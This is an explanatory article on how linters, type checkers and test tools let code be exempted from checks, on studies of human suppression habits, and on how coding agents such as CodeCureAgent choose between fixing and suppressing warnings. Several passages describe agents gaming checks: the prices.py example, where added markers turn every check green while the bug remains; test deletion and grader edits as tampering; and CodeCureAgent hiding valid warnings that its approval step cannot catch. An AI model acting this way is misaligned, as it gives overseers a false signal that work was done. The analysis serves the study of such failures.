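# How coding agents use suppression comments, skip markers and other sanctioned exemptions

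## What suppressions, skips and other exemptions are

Programmers use several kinds of tools to check code. A linter reads source code without running it and warns about likely bugs, insecure calls and style violations. A type checker looks for places where a value of one type, such as text, reaches code that expects another, such as a number. A test framework runs tests, which are short pieces of code that call the program and compare its behaviour with what the programmer expects. A coverage tool records which lines the tests executed. Each of these tools has built-in exemptions, which are permitted ways to stop a check from applying to some code or to a test. A marker is the comment, annotation or decorator that creates an exemption in the source code.

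Programmers often have good reason to use these exemptions. Linters and type checkers produce false positives, which are warnings about problems the code does not have. Some tests can pass only on Windows, and some debugging code never runs during tests. But a marker can silence a correct warning as well as a mistaken one, and it looks the same either way. This problem changes when the programmer is a coding agent, a language model that edits code, runs tools and acts on their output in a loop until it judges a task done.

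### The loop that an exemption interrupts

A checking tool prints the problems it found and returns an exit code, a number that other programs can read. Zero means success. In ESLint, a JavaScript linter, a project sets each rule to "off", "warn" or "error", and only a violation of an "error" rule changes the exit code to 1. According to ESLint's *Configure Rules*, projects typically use "error" to enforce a rule before accepting a change. Similarly, if a project runs Coverage.py, a Python coverage tool, with `--fail-under=90`, the command exits with status 2 when total coverage is below 90%, according to the tool's *Reporting* page.

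On a shared project, a programmer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, which others review before merging. Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs builds, tests and other checks on each pull request and collects their exit codes. Many projects block the merge until every exit code is zero.

When a check fails, someone can fix the code, exempt it from the check, or leave the check failing and raise the issue with whoever owns the rule. A fix and an exemption both make the check pass, so a reviewer who looks only at the green tick beside the pull request cannot tell which happened.

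### Four families of marker

Lint suppressions are the largest family, since almost every linter has its own syntax. These four come from two Python linters, ESLint, and SonarQube, a server that scans code in many languages:

```
example = lambda: 'example'  # noqa: E731
# pylint: disable=no-member
// eslint-disable-next-line no-console -- reason goes here
if (argv != 0) { //NOSONAR
```

The first line silences one error code on one line, but leaving out the colon widens its effect. Flake8's *Selecting and Ignoring Violations* notes that Flake8 then disregards whatever follows `# noqa`, so `# noqa E731` hides every error on the line. The Pylint comment covers a single line when placed at the end of that line, and the rest of a function when placed on its own line inside the function, as the examples in Pylint's *Messages control* show. `NOSONAR` hides everything on its line, including problems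 that arise later. SonarSource's *Editing issues* advises against it because a comment meant to silence a formatting complaint can also hide a security vulnerability.

Type-checker exemptions look much the same. For mypy, a type checker for Python, the marker is `# type: ignore[attr-defined]`, with the error code in brackets. TypeScript, Microsoft's typed version of JavaScript, has `// @ts-ignore`, which hides any error on the next line and takes no error code. Microsoft had long avoided such a comment, and *Announcing TypeScript 2.6 RC* (2017) gave two reasons for adding one: teams moving old JavaScript to TypeScript met patterns that were hard to type, and updates to shared type definitions broke the build of unmaintained projects whose code still worked. The post told users to apply it "very sparingly".

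Developers sometimes use `type: ignore` to suppress a correct error. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) includes an example from an open-source project. The `write` method in a parent class is declared to accept two kinds of byte data, but the subclass's version is declared to accept only one. Mypy is right to report an error, because code written for the parent class could pass the other kind. The developer kept the design and suppressed the error with `# type: ignore[override]`.

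Tests have two sorts of marker. A skip stops a test from running:

```
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="no way of currently testing this")
```

A test marked as an expected failure with `@pytest.mark.xfail` still runs, but its failure doesn't make the test suite fail. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* recommends skips for tests that depend on a platform or an external resource such as a database, and xfail for features not yet built and bugs not yet fixed. The purpose of both, in the guide's words, is "keeping the test suite green". A developer can limit an xfail with `raises=RuntimeError`, so that any other exception still counts as a failure.

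Coverage exclusions remove lines from the count of code that tests should execute. The usual marker is a comment, as in `if debug:  # pragma: no cover`. If the marked line opens a block, such as an `if` clause or a function, the exclusion applies to the whole block. Coverage.py still runs the code and records its execution, so the exclusion changes only the report.

### Configuration files and baselines

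An exemption can also sit outside the code it covers. Flake8 accepts lists of error codes to ignore and files to skip, and mypy can disable an error code for a whole module. Coverage.py accepts patterns, so a single entry, `def __repr__`, excludes every function of that name. Patterns are easy to get wrong. The Coverage.py documentation warns that the pattern `...`, which looks like Python's placeholder for an empty function body, matches any line of more than three characters.

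A baseline is a stored list of existing violations that a tool ignores so that only new ones appear. Teams use one when they switch on a strict rule in an old project with hundreds of violations. ESLint added this feature in 2025. Its command `eslint --suppress-all` writes a file, `eslint-suppressions.json`, which records how many times each source file violates each rule, but not on which lines. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) explains that if a file had two violations of a rule and now has five, ESLint shows all five because it can't reliably tell old from new. If a developer fixes one old violation and adds a new one of the same rule in the same file, the count stays the same and ESLint doesn't report the new one. Running the command again after writing new code also adds that code's violations to the file, even though ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* presents the baseline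 as a way to enforce a rule on new code.

### One function, four exemptions

The file `prices.py` contains a function and one call to it:

```python
1  def average(prices: list[float]) -> float:
2      count = len(prices)
3      if not prices:
4          return 0.0
5      return sum(prices) / len(prices)
6
7
8  week = average((5.0, 4.0))
```

Two tests accompany it. One expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 3. The other expects an empty list to raise an error, which the function fails to do. Suppose that someone now works through the checks from top to bottom and adds a marker each time a tool complains:

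| Tool | Report before | Marker | Report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flake8 | `prices.py:2:5: F841 local variable 'count' is assigned to but never used` | `# noqa: F841` on line 2 | no output |
| mypy | `prices.py:8: error: Argument 1 to "average" has incompatible type "tuple[float, float]"; expected "list[float]"  [arg-type]` | `# type: ignore[arg-type]` on line 8 | `Success: no issues found in 1 source file` |
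| pytest | `1 failed, 1 passed` | `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="empty list")` above the second test | `1 passed, 1 skipped` |
| Coverage.py | 6 statements, 1 missed, 83%, missing: line 4 | `# pragma: no cover` on line 4 | 5 statements, 0 missed, 100% |

Some of the four markers are much better justified than others. Deleting line 2 would have taken less effort than exempting it. The call on line 8 works at runtime, but mypy reports an error because the annotation is too narrow. Changing the annotation to `Sequence[float]`, which accepts both lists and tuples, would fix the cause. The failing test was failing because of a real bug.

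Unlike the other problems, the coverage shortfall did not exist at the start. Only the failing test reached line 4, so skipping it lowered coverage from 100% to 83%, and the last marker then hid the shortfall. An xfail would not have changed coverage, since the test would still have run. With all four markers in place, every check passes, but the function still returns zero for an empty list.

### Formal definitions

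*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a warning as a triple *w* = (*f*, *l*, *k*), made up of the file, the line number and the kind of warning. It defines a suppression *s* as a triple of the same form, made up of the file and line where the suppression appears and the kind of warning it silences. In the example, Flake8's warning is represented by (`prices.py`, 2, F841), and the `noqa` comment is represented by the same triple.

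If *S* is the set of suppressions in a project at one moment and *W* the set of warnings, the suppression-warning map *M* is the set of pairs (*s*, *w*) in which *s* suppresses *w*. A pair belongs to *M* when all three elements match. A marker that covers a function or a file also pairs with warnings on other lines, and the tool's rules determine which ones. Hu and colleagues took the pairs from Pylint itself rather than reimplementing those rules. Pylint can optionally emit a message, described in its *suppressed-message / I0020*, for each warning that a comment has silenced.

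A suppression *s* is useless if *M* contains no pair (*s*, *w*) for any warning *w*. If line 5 of the example were changed to divide by `count`, the variable would no longer be unused, so the `noqa` comment would hide nothing and could be deleted without effect. Useless suppressions are common, making up about half of those in the ten Python projects that the team examined closely. They can do harm later, because a leftover marker will hide the next warning of its kind within its scope.

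The last definition covers that case. *M*(*s*) is the set of warnings that the suppression *s* hides in one version of a file, and *M*′(*s*) is the set it hides in a later version. The suppression is potentially unintended if |*M*(*s*)| < |*M*′(*s*)|, that is, if it hides more warnings than before, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. Because the definition compares totals, it misses cases where one new warning replaces an old one, as an ESLint baseline also does. The authors therefore call their count an underestimate.

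They left out configuration files because these filters apply to the whole code base rather than to specific warnings. The triples therefore describe markers well but include almost nothing about project-wide settings.

### Properties of an exemption

An exemption's scope is how much code it covers, from one line to a whole project. Its specificity depends on how many kinds of problem it silences there, with fewer being more specific. Scope and specificity vary independently. `NOSONAR` silences every kind of problem on one line, while a configuration entry can silence a single error code across a whole project. mypy's *Error codes* recommends naming the code so that a comment meant for one error does not hide a more serious one, and a project can configure mypy to require this.

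Most tools let developers give a reason for an exemption, but few require one. SonarQube's newer marker for C and C++, `sonar-resolve`, requires both a rule name and a comment. The comment in SonarSource's own example is "just because I can". A tool can require a reason, but someone has to read it to judge whether it is good.

It is even rarer for a marker to expire. An ordinary marker stays until somebody deletes it. A few kinds, such as the `@ts-expect-error` comment that Microsoft (2020) introduced in TypeScript, produce an error once there is nothing left to suppress.

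Exemptions also differ in who may grant them. In SonarQube's web interface, only a user with the "Administer Issues" permission can accept an issue or mark it as a false positive, but anyone who can edit the file can suppress the same warning with a `NOSONAR` comment. Tourreau (2015) objected to this in *SonarLint and NOSONAR feature*, a post to SonarQube's user forum. His company had forbidden the comment because "any lazy developer" could use it to get around a problem, and left such decisions to the project's administrator. Some tools let a project enforce such a policy. ESLint's `noInlineConfig` setting disables inline configuration comments, and SonarQube has rules, listed in SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments*, that report each use of `NOSONAR` or `noqa` as an issue.

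### Exemption and tampering

An exemption keeps the check in place and leaves a trace that others can find and reverse. Running Flake8 with `--disable-noqa` brings back every error that a `noqa` comment had hidden, and `pytest --runxfail` treats expected failures as ordinary ones. Tampering, by contrast, changes the check itself so that its result no longer means what people think it means. Examples include deleting a failing test, rewriting its expected value to match the wrong output, and editing the grading script. No option brings back a deleted test, though the project's version history will still contain it.

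Some cases sit close to the line. The pytest guide includes this one, for a file whose tests are all unfinished:

```
pytestmark = pytest.mark.skip("all tests still WIP")
```

At the top of a file with forty tests, that line has the same effect on the exit code as deleting the file. It is still an exemption in form, because the tool documents it, the tests remain in the file, and pytest counts forty skips (though it prints the reasons only on request). Using it is routine in a new project with half-written tests, but it is much closer to deletion if the forty tests passed yesterday and today's change broke one of them. Since the line is the same in both cases, a reviewer has to judge it by the file's history and by what the person or agent making the change was supposed to be doing.

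Agents have more trouble with that last point than people do. Every marker involves two permissions, one from the tool and one from whoever set the task, and an agent can reliably observe only the first. Tourreau's new colleagues could learn about the ban on `NOSONAR` by talking to the administrator. An agent learns of such a rule only if somebody has put it in the instructions, the configuration or a file the agent happens to read. Access control does not help much, because an agent must be able to edit source files to do its job, and adding a marker requires nothing more.

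The instruction itself often leaves the question open. "Get the build passing" could come from a manager who would accept one skipped test before a release, or from one who wants the bug fixed. If the task was to rename a variable elsewhere in the project, an agent that marks the empty-list test in `prices.py` as an expected failure and mentions it in the pull request has behaved reasonably. But if the task was to make `average` handle empty lists, an agent that adds the same marker with the same reason has not done the work.

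## How developers use lint suppressions

Developers suppressed warnings long before coding agents existed, so their habits are an obvious standard for judging an agent's. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Hu and colleagues examined Pylint suppressions in popular Python projects, along with warnings that students left unfixed in Java and JavaScript. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) covers Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, which look for likely bugs in compiled Java code. The two teams reached opposite conclusions about how often developers suppress warnings because they are false positives.

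### How common suppressions are

Hu and colleagues started with 281 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept the 46 that showed signs of using Pylint. Those projects contain 6.69 million lines of code and 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. The rate varies widely between projects. One project, salt, has 3,200 of the suppressions, and 14 projects have none, including rasa, which has 116,615 lines of code. The thumbor project has 255 suppressions in 18,775 lines, or nearly 14 per 1,000.

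Of these suppressions, 35.5% silence warnings about coding conventions, including 639 for one naming rule, `invalid-name`. Another 18.4% silence warnings about code that catches every kind of error instead of a specific one. Unused code accounts for 13.9%, and runtime errors and bugs for 10.4%.

Suppressions seem to be less widespread in Java. Liargkovas and colleagues ranked Java repositories by how closely they resembled the projects of large organisations, then searched 12,720 of them and found 1,425 that referred to FindBugs or SpotBugs. Of these, 168 had a filter file, which lists warnings to ignore and where to ignore them, and 91 had suppression annotations in the code. Twenty had both, so about one in six of the 1,425 projects used suppressions. The team counted each filter entry or annotation once for every kind of warning it silenced, so 5,139 filter entries became 8,298 suppressions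 and 2,329 annotations became 2,943. These totals overstate the number of decisions developers made.

In 26 of the 46 projects, Python developers also filter warnings through configuration files, which Hu and colleagues did not count. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined such files in 3,094 popular Python projects. Of the 651 projects that configure Pylint, 76% set its `disable` option, which turns rules off for the whole project, and 30.1% turn off `invalid-name`. A project that turns off a rule this way needs no suppression comments for it, so a low count of suppressions in the code can mean either that developers fixed their warnings or that they never saw them.

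Surveys also suggest that suppressing warnings is common. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey about program analysis tools, and 375 replied. Of these, 46% said they used some mechanism to suppress warnings. Since 30% used no analysis tools, the share among tool users was probably about two thirds. The respondents' biggest complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default, ahead of bad warning messages and false positives. The survey is ten years old and covers one company, but the complaint fits the later finding that developers mostly suppress warnings about conventions.

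### How suppressions accumulate

To find out how long suppressions last, Hu and colleagues randomly chose ten of their 46 projects from those with at least 30 suppressions and about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes). These ten have about 1.7 suppressions per 1,000 lines, a higher rate than the full sample.

Tracing a suppression through a project's history is harder than tracing a function, because a comment has no name to search for. The team's algorithm first finds where each suppression ends and then works back to where it began:

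1. It compares each commit with the one before and records every suppression that disappeared.
2. It records every suppression still present in the newest commit.
3. For each suppression from the first two steps, it runs `git log` on the line that holds the comment. The command follows that line back through edits and renamed files, and the oldest commit it returns is the one that added the suppression.

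If a developer adds a suppression comment in commit 10, moves it to another line in commit 25 and deletes it in commit 98, the algorithm produces one history, running from commit 10 to commit 98. The team checked 20 histories by hand and found them all correct. They studied at most 1,000 consecutive commits per project and obtained 2,146 histories, about half of them from two projects, dgl and kedro.

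The number of suppressions in a project generally rose over time. In dvc, developers added 55 in a single commit. Some of the largest falls happened for reasons unrelated to the suppressions. The count in dgl dropped from 530 to 230 when its developers deleted 199 files, and kedro's dropped from 290 to 105 when its developers switched to another linter. Of 23 examined commits that removed suppressions, nine did so as a side effect of a larger change, eight removed suppressions that had become useless, and five fixed the underlying problem.

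More than 800 of the 2,146 suppressions lasted less than 309 days. Others stayed for years, and some that developers added to yapf in April 2015 were still there in August 2023. Most removals happened early in a suppression's life. These lifetimes are hard to summarise because a suppression added a month before the study ended counts as a month old, even if it later lasts a decade.

Security monitoring has a similar kind of exemption. Its software raises an alert when activity on a computer matches a detection rule, and analysts add exclusions to rules that keep matching harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Using a standard method that accounts for exclusions not yet withdrawn, the paper estimated that 86.7%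 were still in force after three years. It suggests that people review a rule when it raises false alarms, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review. The same could well be true of a lint suppression, since the linter stops reporting the warning.

### Useless and unintended suppressions

Of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions of the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) were useless, meaning they hid no warnings. Hu and colleagues found useless suppressions in every project, with shares ranging from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. Another 45% of all suppressions hid exactly one warning, and the maximum was 24.

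A suppression often becomes useless because someone fixes the problem and forgets to remove the comment. A change to the linter can also make a suppression useless. Pylint's developers renamed the rule `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`, but several projects kept the old name in their comments. All 99 suppressions that used the old name were useless, while 71 that used the new name still hid warnings. The renaming accounts for about a tenth of the useless suppressions. Without those 99, 48% of all suppressions would still be useless.

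Few projects check for suppressions they no longer need. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but the check is off by default, and Yang and colleagues found that only 3.2% of Pylint projects turn it on.

Hu and colleagues ran Pylint on successive versions of each file to find suppressions that had come to hide more warnings than they did at first. They confirmed 59 such suppressions among 1,537 suppression histories (about 4%), which hid at least 184 additional warnings in total. Of the 59, 34 covered a whole file, although file-level comments were only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions.

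In one test file, a comment near the top silenced Pylint's warning about using another class's private attributes. It initially hid three warnings, all about the same function. It later hid 56 more about a different attribute, the nearest of them 264 lines below the comment. Whoever wrote the later code probably never saw a warning. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings appeared was not the person who added the suppression.

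Six of the 59 suppressions had been useless before they began hiding new warnings. One was a comment that turned off warnings about a method's arguments differing from those in the parent class's version. A developer then changed the parent class but not the method, and the comment hid the new mismatch.

The size of this problem is uncertain. The team found that 969 newly hidden warnings were more than 100 lines from the suppression and 46 were within ten lines. However, the counts in the distance analysis add up to 1,130 warnings, far more than 184, and the paper does not explain the difference. The team also did not establish how many of the hidden warnings pointed to real bugs. A developer who exempts a whole test file from a rule about private attributes may be happy for the exemption to cover later tests too.

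### Why developers suppress warnings

Hu and colleagues used three sources to study why developers suppress warnings or leave them unfixed. They read 46 commits that added or removed Python suppressions, received replies from 11 of the 35 developers they wrote to, and used reports from a software engineering course in which students built 46 Java and JavaScript projects. The students had to fix the warnings from several linters or justify, in a graded report, each one they left, but they did not write suppression comments. After discarding 34 warnings that students had left by mistake, the team had 240 from the course to add to 206 from Python.

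| Reason | Python | Java | JavaScript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 63 | 42 | 53 | 158 |
| Developer's decision | 100 | 13 | 10 | 123 |
| Unsuitable linter configuration | 0 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| Misleading warning message | 12 | 1 | 18 | 31 |
| Correct warning in third-party code | 9 | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| Unknown | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 206 | 61 | 192 | 459 |

Some warnings had more than one reason, so there are more reasons than warnings. False positives are the most common reason overall, at 34.4%, but that ranking depends on the students' JavaScript code. That code accounts for all 97 configuration cases and for 51 false positives that share one cause. PMD, one of the linters, relied on a parser that could not handle JavaScript's `async` and `await` keywords, so it reported necessary error handling as unnecessary. Without those 51 cases, developers' decisions outnumber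 false positives by 123 to 107.

In the Python data alone, developers' decisions account for 100 of the 206 warnings and false positives for 63. This data is better evidence about professional practice because it comes from real suppressions in established projects. In 73 of the 100 cases, the developers preferred their own convention. One developer kept the method name `getvalue()`, which broke Pylint's naming rule, because an external library used the same name. In another 26, they thought the fix was not worth the work. However, the sample covers only 33 commits, and one decision can count many times, as when developers chose not to document 21 methods that they considered self-explanatory.

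Liargkovas and colleagues sampled 368 filter entries and 340 annotations. Two of them independently read the code behind each one and judged why the developer had suppressed the warning. They agreed on 84% of the filter entries and 91% of the annotations before discussing the rest.

| Reason | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the tool misidentified the pattern | 5% | 4% |
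| Wrong tool assumption: the pattern was there, but the code needed no change | 40% | 34% |
| Outside the scope of analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |
| Test code | 7% | 16% |
| Technical debt, easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| Technical debt, needing major changes | 13% | 6% |

Technical debt here means a correct warning that the developer ignored. It accounts for 27% of the filter entries and 34% of the annotations, while false positives account for only 5% and 4%. The authors concluded that toolmakers should put more effort into clearer reports and automatic fixes than into accuracy.

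Much of the conflict with Hu and colleagues' findings comes from how each team defined a false positive. FindBugs warns when a Java class defines its own equality test, `equals`, without also defining `hashCode`. The warning may be irrelevant if the class compares objects without using hash codes. Liargkovas and colleagues classed this as a wrong tool assumption rather than a false positive, because the pattern really was in the code. Hu's team used a broader definition. Their Java false positives include warnings that PMD raised because it wrongly assumed that tests written for Espresso, an Android testing framework, were ordinary unit tests.

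Counting every wrong tool assumption as a false positive would raise the false-positive share to 45% for filter files and 38% for annotations. These figures are upper limits, because wrong tool assumptions also include warnings whose suggested fix was not worth the effort. The 31% in Hu's Python data falls within the resulting range, so the two studies are compatible on this point.

The reasons are also uncertain. The Java team inferred them from code without asking the developers. The students explained their own choices, but they were writing for a grade, which gave them an incentive to make every remaining warning look unhelpful. Even so, both studies found many suppressions of correct warnings. Some of these were deliberate style choices, but the 28% of annotations that hid an easily fixed problem are harder to defend.

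### Security warnings

Suppressing a correct security warning can leave a system open to attack, while suppressing one about a variable name does little harm. Bandit, a security linter for Python, ignores any line marked `# nosec`. According to its documentation, the marker is for lines that someone has reviewed and judged to be false positives or acceptable for another reason, but the comment alone doesn't show whether anyone did that review.

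There seems to be no published count of how often developers use `nosec`, `NOSONAR` or `nosemgrep`, the equivalent marker for the Semgrep scanner. The general studies provide little evidence on this. Only 39 of the 7,357 Python suppressions concerned security, but Pylint is not mainly a security tool. In the Java study, security warnings made up 4% of the filter entries. Liargkovas and colleagues interpreted the low figure as a sign that developers take such warnings seriously, but it could equally mean that the tools produced few of them.

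The closest evidence concerns secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that developers leave in code. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied a software company whose internal tool blocks any change that appears to contain a secret. A developer can remove the secret, abandon the change, or bypass the warning. A special string in the commit message bypasses the warning once, while one in the file or in a separate metadata file bypasses it permanently, much as a `nosec` comment would.

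The researchers surveyed developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous seven days, and those developers classified half of the warnings as false positives. Their other reasons included lack of time, work on projects that would never ship, the difficulty of erasing a secret from a project's history, and a belief that the risk was low. These answers may be biased in the developers' favor, since some developers in pilot surveys worried about being blamed for security flaws. The researchers made the final survey anonymous in response. The company also used a second system to scan for secrets that had got past the first check, so it did not rely on the developers' judgement alone.

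*On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reviews research on security scanners, and more than two thirds of the papers it covers mention false positives as a recurring problem. This count cannot show what share of suppressions false positives explain. Even at the company that Rahman's team studied, developers said that half of the bypassed warnings were not false positives.

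It is also unclear whether people take more care over exemptions that matter more. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no difference in how long exclusions lasted between detection rules that had a backup and rules that were the only defence against a particular attack technique. Only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right filename.

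### What a human baseline can show about agents

These studies show that experienced developers regularly suppress lint warnings, often for good reasons, so a suppression alone is weak grounds for suspicion. An agent that never used suppressions would sometimes have to rewrite correct code to clear a false warning.

They also give a rough idea of which suppressions are unusual. In the ten Python projects, 1,027 of the 1,873 suppressions applied to a single line and only 104 to a whole file. If an agent often exempts whole files, or mostly silences warnings about runtime errors rather than conventions, its behaviour differs from that of these developers and deserves a closer look, though the reason might be innocent, such as unusual code in the project.

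The overall rate is much less useful. An agent that adds two suppressions per 1,000 lines would exceed the average of 1.1, but its rate would still be below thumbor's and well above rasa's. The average also counts the suppressions that remain in finished code after years of additions and deletions. Researchers usually see an agent's suppressions when it first adds them, before anyone can remove them, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

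Configuration also makes it harder to compare suppression counts between people and agents. A person who finds a rule annoying can turn it off for the whole project, as three quarters of the Pylint projects do for at least one rule. An agent told not to change the configuration might have to add a comment each time the rule fires. It would then use more suppressions than the person but exempt less code.

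The most important missing figure is the number of warnings that developers fixed. A study of finished code would treat a developer who suppresses ten warnings and fixes 990 the same as one who suppresses ten and fixes none, because both leave ten suppressions behind. The student reports listed both fixed and remaining warnings, so researchers could calculate a ratio from them, but the published analysis covers only the remaining ones.

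Even a good estimate of the human ratio would not show how much suppression is too much. Between a quarter and a third of the Java suppressions hid correct warnings that developers had put off fixing, and an agent that matched the human ratio would copy this bad habit. Agents can also make some fixes much faster. A developer may reasonably decide not to spend an afternoon documenting 21 obvious methods, but an agent could do it in a minute or two. An agent therefore usually has a weaker case than a person for suppressing a warning only because the fix takes effort. If the warning is a false positive, suppressing it is as justified for an agent as for a person.

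## How coding agents choose between fixing and suppressing a warning

An agent has to recognise a false positive before it can suppress one. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a system that does this in a separate step. It first decides whether each SonarQube warning about Java code is valid, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. General-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code follow no such fixed procedure, and researchers know much less about how they choose.

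### How CodeCureAgent classifies a warning

CodeCureAgent handles one warning at a time. Its first component, the classifier, receives the rule, the file, the line and SonarQube's message. It can read the rule's documentation, open files, search the project, and look up where the code defines or uses a name. When it has enough information, or has used up its 20 rounds, it answers three yes-or-no questions and explains each answer:

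1. Did SonarQube raise the warning correctly, and does the rule apply here?
2. Might the developer have broken the rule on purpose?
3. Can the code be changed to satisfy the rule without breaking anything?

It then labels the warning a true positive or a false positive. Because of the second question, "false positive" here can include a correct warning about a deliberate design choice.

One warning in the project Nukkit shows why the third question matters. SonarQube reported that a private field was never used, and a developer following the rule's documentation would have deleted it. But the class had an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates Java code, and the generated code used the field. Deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube stopped raising this false positive.

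After the verdict, a second component edits the code. If the verdict was "true positive", it has the full set of search tools and up to 40 rounds to produce a fix. If the verdict was "false positive", it can only read lines, write the suppression and mark the job finished. It works from the classifier's explanation and cannot overturn the verdict, so the classifier's mistakes end up in the code.

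### Why the prompt prefers NOSONAR

In Java, SonarQube's `//NOSONAR` comment hides every warning on its line, while the `@SuppressWarnings` annotation hides only warnings from the rule it names, but throughout a whole method or class. The prompt tells CodeCureAgent to prefer `//NOSONAR`, because an annotation on a large class may hide other warnings of the same kind, including warnings about code added later. Hu and colleagues saw this happen with comments that covered whole Python files.

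The preference has a cost, which is visible in one of the system's own suppressions. The project Amidst has a method that compares two software versions by calling the opposite comparison with its arguments swapped. SonarQube's rule S2234 warned that the arguments were in the wrong order. CodeCureAgent looked up every use of both methods, concluded that the swap was intentional, and added a comment:

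```java
return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1); //NOSONAR Intentional param inversion
```

The alternatives would have hidden different things:

| Later change | `//NOSONAR` on the line | Annotation for S2234 on the method | Annotation for S2234 on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different problem appears on this line | Hidden | Reported | Reported |
| Another method in the class swaps arguments by mistake | Reported | Reported | Hidden |

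An annotation on this method would have been better than the comment, because the method contains only one statement and the annotation would have covered almost the same code while leaving every other rule active. A line-level comment is safer when the only alternative is an annotation on a long method or a class. An agent could compare the two each time instead of following a fixed preference.

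### What the approval step checks

Before CodeCureAgent accepts an edit, it runs three checks:

1. It builds the project and rejects the edit if the code does not compile.
2. It runs SonarQube again and compares the new report with the old one, allowing for lines that have moved. The original warning must be gone, and no new warning may have appeared.
3. It runs the project's tests, all of which must pass.

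If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. This works well for fixes. In the OpenTripPlanner project, SonarQube warned that the program unpacked archive files without limiting their size, so an attacker could crash it with a small file that expands enormously. The agent's first attempts at adding limits did not compile. The next attempt compiled, but it repeated a piece of text often enough to trigger a new warning. After the agent corrected that, two tests failed because the limit was too strict. The agent raised the limit, and the next version passed.

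The checks barely test a suppression. A comment does not change what the program does, so the project normally still builds and the tests give the same results. The second check only establishes that the warning has gone, which is the comment's purpose. If the classifier had mistaken the archive warning for a false positive, a single comment would probably have passed all three checks at the first attempt and left the program open to attack. The checks also would not stop the agent from adding `//NOSONAR` to a warning it had been told to fix.

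Joos and colleagues measured what the checks contribute by removing them. Without the tests, the system accepted 9 edits that the full procedure would have rejected. Without the second SonarQube run as well, it accepted 123, and with no checks it accepted 249. These figures use the full procedure as the standard of correctness, so they exclude any wrong suppression that passes all three checks.

A project could turn on the SonarQube rule that reports each use of `NOSONAR`. The second check should then reject every such suppression, including justified ones, because each would trigger a new warning.

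### How often CodeCureAgent suppresses a valid warning

The team tested the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. They chose one warning at random for each of the 291 rules that had produced any, then chose another 709 at random from the rest. The agent judged 696 to be true positives and 304 (30.4%) to be false positives. Its edits passed all three checks for 96.8% of the warnings, including 303 of the 304 suppressions. The team calls edits that pass all three "plausible" fixes. Each warning took about four minutes and cost 2.9 cents on average.

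One of the authors then checked the 291 warnings that represented one rule each, discussing unclear cases with the others. The classification was correct for 267 of them (91.8%), but the errors fell mostly on one side:

| Agent's verdict | Warnings checked | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid warning, so fix it | 191 | 5 | 2.6% |
| False positive, so suppress it | 100 | 19 | 19.0% |

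If the same error rate held for all 304 suppressions, about 58 (304 × 0.19) would be wrong, so CodeCureAgent would hide roughly 58 valid warnings for every 1,000 it processed. Because only 100 suppressions were checked, sampling error alone allows for anything from about 38 to 84. The checked warnings also weight rare and common rules equally, so the rate in an ordinary project could be different.

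Faulty fixes were less common. Of the 191 warnings the agent decided to fix, 8 received an incorrect edit that passed every check. The authors did not judge the edits for the 5 false positives it tried to fix, so the total is between 8 and 13. Scaled up in the same way, this gives 29 to 47 faulty fixes per 1,000 warnings, even though there were more than twice as many attempts.

Joos and colleagues regard the imbalance as fairly harmless. They argue that the agent tends to miss repairs rather than make unwanted changes, and that a suppression doesn't alter the program's behaviour. The behaviour is indeed unchanged, but wrongly suppressing a warning is worse than leaving it unfixed. If the agent gives up on a valid warning, SonarQube keeps reporting it and someone might fix it later. After a suppression, the next developer sees no warning and may take the comment as a sign that somebody has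 already looked into it.

Forbidding agents to suppress warnings would create other errors. The team compared CodeCureAgent with Sorald, an older tool that applies ready-made fixes for 30 rules and assumes that every warning is valid. Of the 62 test warnings that Sorald could handle, six were false positives where following the rule would have broken the code.

The classifier's 24 mistakes had two main causes. In 11 cases the model ignored evidence it had already collected, and in another 11 it had too little information, usually because SonarQube documented the rule poorly. The experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of the first kind. Better documentation would help with the second. The approval step would still accept any wrong suppressions that remained.

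A human reviewer could catch incorrect suppressions. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that tries to fix existing lint warnings and turns each successful fix into a commit for a developer to review. If developers reviewed only CodeCureAgent's suppressions this way, they would read 304 short edits per 1,000 warnings, and about one in five of those edits would be wrong.

### What general-purpose agents do with warnings

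Most agents encounter lint warnings while working on another task. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a setting called "Iterate on Lints" that makes the agent try to fix lint errors automatically. A user complained in the Cursor forum thread *Lintern fixing...best practice* that the agent spent half its time on these errors and sometimes introduced new ones. Such an agent has the same options as CodeCureAgent, but no step that makes it check whether the warning is valid.

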